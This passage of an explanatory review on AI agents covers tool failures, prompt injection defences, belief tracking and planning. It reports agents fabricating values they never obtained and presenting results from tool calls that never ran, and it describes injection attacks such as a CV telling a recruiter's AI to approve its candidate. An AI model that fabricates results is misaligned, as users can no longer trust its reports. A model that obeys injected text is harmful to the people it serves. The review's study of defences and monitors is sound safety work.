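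Further training helped less. The most consistent method trained models to prefer responses that did not adopt a wrong tool result. At most, it reduced adoption of wrong results by 4.7 points, and that model's accuracy with correct results also fell by 1.7 points. Other methods made some models more likely to adopt errors.

A model may already contain the information needed to spot a wrong tool result. In the three models examined, a simple classifier could tell from the internal activations, almost without error, whether an arithmetic result was corrupted. Shifting the activations in the direction that separated corrupted from correct results generally made the models less likely to adopt the tool's result. But this clearly improved accuracy in only one model, and a strong shift harmed all three even when the tool was right.

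### When a tool fails

Wrong answers like these look normal. Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents do when a tool breaks, whether or not its output makes the failure obvious. They gave agents real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool call fail in one of nine ways. Each of the 30 tasks had another route to the answer. The agents used four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

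The team classified each of 2,100 runs as a correct answer, an honest failure or a fabrication. In an honest failure, the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result. In a fabrication, it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

| Fault (% of runs) | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
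| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| All nine faults | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%), but fabricated in 19% of runs.

"Fabricated" covers two faults. Some agents stated values they had never obtained. The agent that added up half the revenue figures used real figures but treated them as complete, which Kaynar and colleagues call *silent ingestion*. To test whether the content of a return caused the fabrication, they made the same calls fail and varied only what came back. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal.

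When a persistent fault was visible, agents that repeated the failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it would have returned the same faulty data, so the agent needed to notice the fault and try another approach.

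Removing the models' written reasoning raised the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%. An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. Such an instruction does little for an agent that has not noticed anything is missing.

The team's main remedy was a monitor. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitored each run after the first visible error and could send the agent advice. Ordinary code then checked whether the values in the final answer appeared in any tool return, and recalculated sums, averages and counts. Finally, the model checked whether the answer addressed the right question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

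With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Much of the benefit came from checking values with code. An earlier version, which used only a model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of 324 such runs because no visible error triggered it. An answer calculated from half the rows passes any check against those same rows. Detecting the missing rows requires another measurement, such as a separate count of the rows in the table.

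Sometimes an agent reports a result from a tool that never ran. Gurram found that this happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. In nearly all the cases with detailed logs, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same text. The harness checked for a final answer first and stopped when it found one, so the call never ran and the reported result was only the model's prediction of the tool's output. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. The harness is therefore partly at fault, and running the call before accepting an answer would avoid this failure.

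### How much noisy tools lower success rates

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to either the tools or the user's messages in existing benchmarks. The kinds of noise come from records of real interactions, but the team tuned the noise to disrupt one strong model as much as possible while leaving every task solvable, so the results reflect bad conditions rather than typical ones.

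On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the models in the paper's results had an average success rate of 64% without noise, 56% with noisy users and 42% with noisy tools. With noisy tools, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61%, and Qwen3-Max, with reasoning turned on, fell from 87% to 56%. The paper's main figure, an average drop of 20.8%, combines both kinds of noise and so understates the effect of noisy tools. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often use common sense to interpret a confusing request, but has no other source for a fact about its environment that a tool fails to provide.

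Outright tool failures lowered success more than incomplete returns did, even though partial data produces the most fabrications. Both findings can hold because a success rate doesn't distinguish a reported failure from a confident wrong answer. The table of faults above shows the same pattern. Agents refused access to a file were right only 6.6% of the time, but they usually reported the problem. With partial data they were right more often, but they usually gave no sign when they were wrong.

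Training with noisy tools and users improves an agent's performance. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on a mixture of clean and noisy tasks and raised the noise as the model improved. The model then solved 43.2% of the retail tasks in the noisy version of τ²-bench, compared with 37.7% after similar training without noise and 31.1% before either kind of training. It also improved on the ordinary benchmarks.

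### Observations that contain instructions

The errors described so far give an agent a false picture of its environment. A tool can also return text that changes what the agent tries to do.

In classical control, a false reading changes only the measured value. In the cruise controller's formula, u = 10(r − y), that value is the speedometer reading y. Someone who tampers with the speedometer can make the car go too fast, but cannot change the reference r or the gain of 10, so an engineer can work out in advance the worst that a false reading could do.

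An agent's instructions, task and tool results share one context, and the model has to work out from the text which is which. If a returned document contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV containing text that tells a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate.

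Such text does not change the agent's control law, since the model's weights stay the same, just as the cruise controller's formula does. But an observation can affect more of the agent's behaviour than of the cruise controller's. A false speed reading can only move the throttle up or down, whereas a false instruction can lead the agent to do anything its tools allow.

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, named after Boyd's loop of observe, orient, decide and act, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue that agents' vulnerability to malicious text is architectural and that better filters will not remove it. An agent has to read unvetted sources because that is where the useful information is. The model then processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way and cannot mark some words as having more authority than others. Putting markers around the untrusted text doesn't solve this, because an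 attacker can write markers too. Malicious text may also stay in the agent's history and affect later turns. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

The essay also contrasts text with radar, because radar echoes have to obey physics while anyone can write anything in a document. This part of the argument is weaker, since people do fool physical sensors. The essay itself mentions stealth and jamming, and the worker who held a thermometer under a cold tap needed no special skill. Physical readings can be quite untrustworthy, but an ordinary control system is protected because its readings cannot act as commands.

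Engineers have separated commands from data before. Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the exchange. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, which stopped this. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers can now avoid by sending the user's input separately from the command.

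David C doubts that language models will get such a complete fix. Databases have always treated commands and data differently, so their designers could enforce that distinction, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text. Developers can train a model to prioritize trusted instructions, but according to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk without eliminating it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and does not settle whether it is possible.

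### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

The main response to Raghavan and Schneier is to accept that models are vulnerable and try to protect the system around them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

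In one design, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything. If a user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text in a calendar entry could corrupt the body of the email, but it could not change the recipient or add another action.

This protection comes from choosing the actions in open loop, which gives up much of the benefit of feedback. For example, an agent restoring a web service cannot commit to clearing the disk before it has run the diagnostic.

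Another design recovers some feedback by using two models. One plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. The second model can only return its answer in a restricted form or store it under a label that the planning model can use without access to the contents. For the web service, the planning model could write a short program in advance that runs the diagnostic, has the second model reduce the output to "disk" or "database", and makes the matching repair. The observation would then have a limited role, much as y does in the cruise controller's formula: a misleading line in the output could still cause the wrong repair, but not a third, unplanned action.

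A fixed plan can still go wrong if it uses a false value. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice exactly as planned, but to an account number that an attacker has put on the invoice. The paper's system plans everything in advance and labels each piece of data by how trustworthy its source is. It rejects the plan if untrusted data would determine a sensitive action.

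They tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of ordinary tasks and prompt injection attacks. With the checks switched on, the attack they used never succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the ordinary tasks, down from 53.0%. Both figures are for an agent that plans in advance, so the checks alone account for the 24-point drop. Many legitimate tasks depend on outside information. For example, an agent cannot pay an invoice if it is not allowed to use the account number on it. The web-service program would fail in the same way if the system treated the diagnostic's output as untrusted and the repairs as sensitive.

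Other designs try to reduce this drawback by relaxing the separation. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) objects that complete isolation blocks untrusted data even when the user wants a decision based on it, and allows controlled use in such cases. Under strict tracking, an agent that has read any untrusted text may also be unable to take further sensitive actions. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by handling such text in a separate branch that can return only results of a fixed form, so the main agent can continue.

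*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports that the loss of usefulness need not be severe. In this system, a trusted program must authorise every external action, and the model sees reference numbers instead of sensitive data, and short summaries for planning. Attacks succeeded 0.64% of the time on AgentDojo, and the agent still completed a usable share of its tasks.

This result cannot be compared directly with Girrens and Wang's. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that studies of these defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, and that together they establish only a partial reduction in risk. A low attack rate on a benchmark is also a weaker guarantee than an engineer can give for the cruise controller, because it covers only the attacks in the benchmark.

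## How does the agent keep track of the state of the world?

An agent can rarely tell what state the environment is in from one tool result. The diagnostic in the web-service example reports the wrong fault 15% of the time, and a log may cover only the last hour. The agent therefore has to combine each new result with what it learned before, and allow for whatever has changed since. The *Bayes filter* is an estimator that does this in two steps.

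### Predict, then correct

The filter works on a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a list of possible states, actions and observations, and three functions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. Z(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agent then observes o. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

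The *belief* b(s) is the probability that the environment is in state s, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. After each action, the filter predicts what the action has done. The environment could have reached s′ from any earlier state, so the filter adds up the possibilities:

b̄(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all states s.

When the observation arrives, the filter corrects the prediction. Bayes' rule multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of getting that observation in that state:

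b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / N,

where N is the sum of the top line over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the web-service example, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the disk is full. Running the diagnostic doesn't change the server, so the prediction is also 0.5. If the diagnostic points to the disk, the new belief is 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. If a second, independent diagnostic also points to the disk, the belief rises to 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.97. If the second one points to the database instead, the two results cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

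The prediction step matters more once the agent changes something. Suppose clearing a full disk restores the service 90% of the time, and the agent clears the disk when it is 97% sure the disk is full. Before checking the result, it should expect an 87.3% chance that the service works, a 9.7% chance that the disk is still full, and a 3% chance that the database has crashed. It then loads a test page, which fails. If a working service fails this test 5% of the time and a broken one always fails it, the probability of a crashed database rises from 3% to 18%.

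### Why the belief is enough

A belief is a *sufficient statistic* for choosing actions, which means that an agent with the right belief gains nothing from also having the rest of its history. The expected reward of an action is Σ b(s) R(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. The same is true of the probability of each possible observation, and of the belief that would follow it. The best score the agent can expect from now on therefore depends only on b as well:

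V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ],

where the second sum runs over observations, b′ is the belief after observing o, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, also prove a converse. Any other summary that an agent can update one step at a time, and that predicts states and observations equally well, has to contain at least as much information as the belief.

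An agent's estimation can be tested by giving it the same evidence in different orders. If two independent diagnostics point to the disk and a third points to the database, the belief that the disk is at fault should end at 0.85 whatever order the results arrive in. An agent that repairs the disk after one order and hands over to a human after another is reacting to the order, which has no bearing on the fault.

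### The Kalman filter

If the state is a number, such as a robot's position, a list of probabilities becomes awkward. The *Kalman filter* is the Bayes filter for states that change linearly, with errors that all follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. The agent can then store its belief as just two numbers, an estimate and its variance, which is the expected squared error.

Suppose a robot estimates that it is 10 metres along a corridor, with a variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 metres). A sensor puts it at 15 metres, with a variance of 1. The filter calculates a *gain*, the weight that the new reading deserves:

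gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8
new estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 14
new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The new variance is smaller than that of either the old estimate or the reading, because the two errors are independent. If the robot drives 3 metres and wheel slip adds a variance of 0.5, the prediction step moves the estimate to 17 and raises the variance to 1.3. The gain for the next reading will be about 0.57 if the sensor is as accurate as before.

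### Counting evidence once

Both filters assume that, for a given state, the error in each new reading is unrelated to the errors in earlier readings. An agent that reads the same log twice breaks this assumption. The second reading was certain to match the first whichever fault is present, so it provides no new evidence about the fault, and the belief should stay at 0.85.

Counting one log as two would raise the probability from 0.85 to 0.97 and make a bad repair look worthwhile. At 0.85, a repair loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100), while at 0.97 it would appear to gain about 6.7.

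Many cases fall in between, such as two dashboards that draw partly on the same monitoring program. Suppose that half the time the second diagnostic repeats the first one's result, and otherwise it is independent. Two agreeing results then justify a belief of 0.90, and a repair still loses about a point on average. To calculate this belief correctly, an estimator has to track the source of each piece of evidence.

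### Text in place of a belief

Most AI agents do none of this arithmetic and work from the growing text of their history instead.

The full text contains at least as much information as the belief, since anyone who knew T and Z could calculate the belief from it. But the model has to extract the answer from the text each time. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories can justify the same belief but differ in order, length, formatting or the reasoning written along the way, and that a language model will generally respond to them differently.

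They measured this in a simulated attack on a computer network, using 24 pairs of histories that imply equal beliefs. One agent kept its belief as a paragraph that it rewrote on each turn. In about a quarter of the pairs, its choices after the two histories did not overlap at all. Another agent, which received the exact probabilities, was more consistent, but its choices also differed within some pairs. The team sampled only five choices per history, so chance accounts for some of the variation in both agents.

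### Shortening the history

On long tasks, the text outgrows what the model can take in or use well, so the harness has to shorten it, which developers call *compaction*. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction has become routine, and Anthropic recommends doing it well before the context is full. For some tasks, Anthropic suggests starting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

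The most common method is to have a language model summarise the older turns. This works somewhat like a filter, since each new summary replaces the last and draws on both it and recent observations. But no formula determines what the new summary should contain. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that when a model compresses 96,000 tokens at once, its summaries are short and inconsistent.

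*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compared summarising with keeping everything and with deleting the oldest turns. The agents used simulated apps in AppWorld and office software in OfficeBench, and ran each task three times.

| Tasks solved (%) | Full history | Old turns deleted | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1 | 53.2 | 76.8 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 74.8 |
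| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1 | 62.1 | 78.9 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 84.2 |

Deleting old turns did the most harm. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 30 steps per task with this method, compared with 12 with the full history.

Summaries caused a different kind of error. Min and Chen traced 35 failed AppWorld runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in what the environment had returned, and 3 contradicted it. In one run, the user had asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary gave the next step as sending the list of films, so the agent sent every title listed in a note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

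In a Bayes filter, only observations and the known effects of actions can change the belief. But summary instructions usually also require decisions and next steps, which the agent can't later tell apart from facts. In a sample of 26,881 summary entries, a judge model found no source for 67.7% of the to-do items, compared with 3.4% of the exact names and identifiers.

Deleting the entries without a source raised GPT-5.6 Luna's AppWorld score from 76.8% to 82.1%. Across all four combinations of model and benchmark, it raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But entries with a source were only slightly more accurate than those without (92.2% against 90.6%). The deletions probably help because the original task stays in the context, so the agent relies on the user's own words instead of a paraphrase. That would not work in a long conversation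 where the summary had replaced some of the user's requests.

An earlier comparison had more favorable results for dropping information. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They *masked* tool results more than ten turns old, replacing each with a short placeholder, and kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions instead of deleting whole turns.

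| Tasks solved (cost per task) | Full history | Old results masked | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

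Each success rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, and shortening the history made a statistically significant difference to success only in the last row. Masking was usually the cheapest option, partly because summaries made some runs longer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up.

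The two experiments are compatible because an agent that has lost whole turns may have no record of opening a file, whereas a coding agent can usually reopen a file whose contents the harness has masked. Its record of actions shows which file to open. The masking window also has to suit the harness. In a different harness that kept failed retries in the history, the ten-turn window made performance much worse, and the team had to lengthen it to 58 turns to match the performance of summarising.

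Some developers train models to compress their own histories. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes summary writing in the agent's training and reports that task success depends heavily on the quality of the summaries. However, *RECAP* (2026) notes that one compression decision can affect many later actions and summaries, which makes it hard to judge any single summary by whether the task succeeded.

### Failing to revise

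An agent may not update its beliefs even when a new observation is in its context. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe a household agent that looks at a table with a knife on it, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches elsewhere. They call the cause *belief inertia*.

To study this, they collected 100 cases in which a trained agent ignored an important observation in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They added a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact to the agent's history and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct answer. They also subtracted any preference for "yes" or "no" that the model had without the history.

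Before its last action, the model didn't lean strongly towards any answer. After the action, but before the result arrived, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The result moved it slightly in the right direction, but on average it stayed wrong. When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the history, the model answered correctly and the agents completed more of the tasks.

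The team chose these cases because the agents had ignored an observation, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. The description of the true state may also have contained more information than the observation they ignored. Still, the experiment suggests that these agents could have acted well if they had taken in what they observed.

In a Kalman filter, belief inertia would correspond to a gain that is too low. The agents in the previous section that adopted false search results had the opposite fault. Instructing an agent to give more weight to observations, or less, would therefore help with one problem and worsen the other. A filter avoids this by setting the gain according to how reliable the estimate and the reading are, but an agent usually has no measure of either.

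Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the filter's two steps. On each turn, the agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with what it observed, and then rewrites a short description of the world, which replaces the history. However, the model writes its expectation when the new observation is already in its context, so the expectation is not a true prediction.

Across three benchmarks, the method raised success rates by an average of 3.28 points with prompt changes alone and 10.37 points when the team also trained the models. The trained models were small, with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2, using ReAct-style reasoning, gained 0.7 to 3.1 points. A version that only told the agent to reflect several times used more text and did worse (46.3% against 49.8% on ALFWorld).

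### Giving the agent an estimator

The most literal solution is to run a Bayes filter outside the model, as Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine does. Ordinary code updates the probabilities after each observation. The language model receives only the current probabilities, not the history, and picks an action.

They tested it on the *Tiger problem*, a standard exercise that uses the same numbers as the web-service example. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, which corresponds to running the diagnostic, or open a door, which corresponds to attempting a repair.

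| Tiger problem, GPT-4o, 40 games each | Opened the safe door | Average number of times it listened | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 80% | 0 | −12.00 |
| Belief kept as free text | 80% | 0 | −12.00 |
| Belief-State Engine | 95% | 1.45 | 3.06 |

The other two agents opened a door on their first turn in every game, which is a bad bet with an 85% chance of being right. The agent with the filter often waited for more evidence.

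The result is less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals for all three average scores include zero. In the team's 25-game rerun with the same settings, the Belief-State Engine opened the safe door in 84% of games and scored −9.23 on average. The abstract lists six rival methods, but the experiments cover only the two in the table. Once the probabilities had been calculated, a few lines of code could have chosen the action just as well as GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did.

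In the network attack, the agent had to find out which of six machines were vulnerable, which gives 64 possible states. The filter did not clearly help here. The agent that kept its belief as free text averaged 7.87 points, compared with −2.80 for the Belief-State Engine and −5.40 for the agent with only the latest observation, but the margins of error overlap heavily.

A looser approach is to train a model to keep a compact description in words. In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the description contains the task, the current stage of progress, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available, and a few saved observations. On each turn, the model decides whether to save the last observation, updates the stage and picks an action. *PABU* states that this description is not an estimate of probabilities.

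PABU completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system trained on the same set of runs. It did worse than that system on two small sets of tool-query tasks, one about weather (35% against 60%) and one about films (75% against 90%).

Most of PABU's advantage may come from its training rather than its description of the state. On ALFWorld, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 48.5% of tasks when given the full history and ordinary training. Training it only on actions that made progress raised this to 80.5%, and then replacing unhelpful actions in the training data with helpful ones raised it to 84.5%. Swapping the history for the compact description added the last 5.5 points of the 41.5-point gain, bringing the model to 90.0%, and halved the text it had to read.

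Neither a summary nor PABU's description has a fixed place to record uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to a service time out several times. If the agent stores only "the service has failed", it will stop calling the service and never find out that the problem was temporary. The paper's system stores both explanations, each with a score, and shows them to the agent.

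When new evidence of strength e supports a conclusion with score p, the new score is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − e), up to a limit of 0.99. Two pieces of evidence of strength 0.7 give 0.91. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the score drops to 0.25, however high it was. In the web-service example, a Bayes filter with a belief of 0.97 would fall only to 0.85 after one contrary diagnostic. The formula does not account for overlap between sources, so it could count the same log twice. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are a language model's ratings and not calibrated probabilities.

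On ALFWorld, the system solved 59.9% of tasks using half the available store of past experience, and 58.7% using all of it. The best rival memory system solved 54.0%. Replacing the scored conclusions with single ones cut the success rate to 28.7%. Several rivals that also store single conclusions did far better, so the modified version must have had some other weakness, and the drop is larger than the benefit of keeping alternatives.

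Other designs divide the work between components. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), one model lists claims about the world and how uncertain it is about them, and another uses that list and the latest observation, rather than the full history, to choose actions. *Beyond Memory* (2026) adds a component that checks each change to the agent's belief against the evidence, and a procedure for recovering when the agent gets stuck in a wrong belief.

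### What a filter needs to know

A Bayes filter needs a complete list of states, along with the transition probabilities T and the observation probabilities Z. The Tiger problem supplies all of these, but an agent repairing real software usually has none of them. The service might be down because of an expired certificate, a bad update or a fault nobody has seen before, and the agent has no table showing how likely each cause is to produce a particular error message.

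If the true cause is missing from the list, the filter will divide all its probability among the wrong causes. Adding an entry for "something else" helps, but someone has to guess the numbers for it. For example, the agent might give this entry a starting probability of 10%, split the rest evenly between the disk and the database, and assume that the diagnostic names the disk half the time when the cause is something else. After two diagnostics name the disk, the agent's belief that the disk is at fault is then 0.90 instead of 0.97. If a wrong repair still loses 100 points, those two guesses are enough to make the repair no longer worthwhile.

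The list of possible states can also be too long to track, since thirty yes-or-no facts about a server produce more than a billion combinations. Methods such as *particle filters* track a sample of possible states instead of all of them, but these methods still require the probability of each observation in a given state. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest learning these probabilities from data, and acknowledge that their guarantees are lost if the model of the environment is wrong.

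An explicit filter therefore makes most sense for narrow, repetitive decisions with good records. A company that has logged thousands of outages could estimate how often each fault occurs and how often its diagnostic is wrong. An agent could then use a filter to choose between known faults, and fall back on reading the logs when none of them fits the evidence.

### Can a capable model do without an estimator?

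The full history contains everything needed to calculate the belief, so a good enough model might be able to infer what it needs from the history alone. Min and Chen's results are the best support for this view. Their agents had no explicit belief, yet keeping the full history beat every method of compression on AppWorld for both models. But the tasks were short, with histories whose peak length averaged only 7,000 to 14,000 tokens, and the team set artificially small limits to force any compression.

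In the coding experiment, which used longer runs of up to 250 turns, the full history had a clear advantage with only one of five model settings, at more than twice the cost. In PABU's comparison, a small model did better with a compact description than with the full history, even when the training data had the same improvements in both cases. In the cases of belief inertia, the agent ignored the observation at the end of its history, so having the information available was not enough. Those agents used small models, and larger ones may do better.

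None of these experiments compares agents given the full history with agents given the exact belief, with everything else equal. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned such a test, using a ReAct agent that keeps a growing log, but did not run it because of the cost. On the Tiger problem, a current model might well count the growls in the log and match the filter. A task lasting days is harder, because the harness has to discard most of the history and nobody can list all the states.

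## How does the agent plan, and how far ahead?

An agent that knows the state must still decide what to do. Before acting, it can plan only the next step, every step to the end of the task, or some number in between.

### Four ways to plan

The table lists four common methods, with the number of model calls each would need for a task of ten steps.

| Method | What the agent does | Model calls | Typical failure |
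|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Chooses each tool call after reading the last result | 10 | Goes round in circles, or takes a step that blocks a later one |
| Fixed plan | Writes all ten tool calls, which the harness then runs | 1 | One unexpected result makes the rest of the plan wrong |
| Revised plan | Writes a plan, and rewrites the rest of it after a surprise | 1, plus 1 per surprise | Overlooks the surprise |
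| Search | Predicts the results of several actions before choosing each one | About 180 | Relies on a wrong prediction |

The figure of 180 assumes that the agent considers eight actions at each step. It makes one call to propose them, one to predict each action's result, one to score each result and one to choose an action.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent that chooses one step at a time processes its whole history on every call. With a fixed plan, a cheaper model can carry out the steps, and independent steps can run in parallel. The guide recommends choosing step by step for exploratory work and planning in advance for well-defined tasks with known tools. Developers often combine the two, with the main stages fixed in advance and the steps within each stage chosen one at a time.

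A fixed plan runs in open loop. It can include branches, such as "if the diagnostic names the disk, clear it; otherwise repair the database", but ten steps with two possible results each give 1,024 paths. Even then, the plan is no help if a step has a result that nobody listed.

### Comparing the methods

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues ran the same models with several planning methods. One method split the task into subgoals and gave each to a separate worker. Their version of search wrote up to four plans, carried out each one from a freshly reset environment, and had a judge model pick the best run, rather than predicting the results.

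| Tasks solved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | ALFWorld (household chores) | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | WebArena (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Fixed plan | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Revised plan | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Subgoals | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Several plans tried | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

With this model, revising the plan beat leaving it fixed on all three benchmarks, though by only about two points outside ALFWorld. With the other two models in the study, fixed plans usually did better outside ALFWorld. Qwen3.6-35B, for instance, solved 30.3% of the programming tasks with fixed plans and 23.9% with revised ones. Search, which tries several plans, has an advantage because it gives the agent three or four attempts. But step-by-step agents given three attempts and the same judge still scored 12 to 38 points lower than search on ALFWorld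 and 15 to 23 points lower on WebArena, so the extra attempts explain only part of the difference.

No method was best in every case. Gemma-4-26B, for example, did best with fixed plans on Mind2Web, another set of web tasks. When the models chose a method for themselves, their choices worked no better than assigning the same mix of methods to tasks at random.

Giving a step-by-step agent a written plan had little effect by itself. On three of the four benchmarks, agents carried out all the steps of their plans in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, and they did so less often when the plans were longer. These percentages are rough, because the automatic check that produced them agreed only weakly with two human annotators, who also agreed only weakly with each other. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. Shakey's monitor skipped steps that had become unnecessary, which this check would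 have counted as a failure.

A plan can make an agent do worse. In the pilot study in *VReAct* (2026), agents got the right answer in 1 of 12 runs in which they carried out a plan and in 12 of 15 runs without one. The harness allowed twelve steps, so a plan with four subtasks left three steps for each. That was just enough to retrieve a document, read it and finish, with no second search if the first one failed. The samples are very small and mix different configurations, but dividing a fixed number of steps among subtasks would constrain any agent.

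### Why feedback doesn't always help

An agent that can observe its environment should do at least as well as one that plans blind. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, prove this for their test environment, because the agent can look up the task, write the same plan it would have written blind, and carry it out.

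The four models tested did worse when they acted through tools than when they wrote a whole plan, even though they could check the current state at any time while acting. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable puzzles when it wrote a whole plan with the best prompt, but at most 40% when it acted through tools. Across all four models, agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. Most failed runs ended with an action that was impossible in the current state.

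The design of the test gave feedback little chance to help. Nothing in the puzzles happened by chance, so a correct plan could not go wrong, and a single impossible action ended the run, so an agent could not learn from it. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are also old and have no built-in reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The proof doesn't depend on the model, though, so developers can use it as a check. An agent that does better when it plans without feedback is using its observations badly.

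The same models rarely noticed when a task was impossible. They recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable puzzles.

### Model predictive control

Control engineers have a standard way to plan ahead without committing to the plan, called *model predictive control* (MPC). The controller goes through the same steps over and over:

1. Predict what each possible sequence of actions would do over the next H steps. H is called the *horizon*.
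2. Calculate the cost of each sequence and find the cheapest.
3. Carry out only the first action of that sequence.
4. Observe the new state, and start again from there.

If f is the model and c is the cost of being in a state, the controller chooses the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise

J = c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(x_H), where each xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, aₖ).

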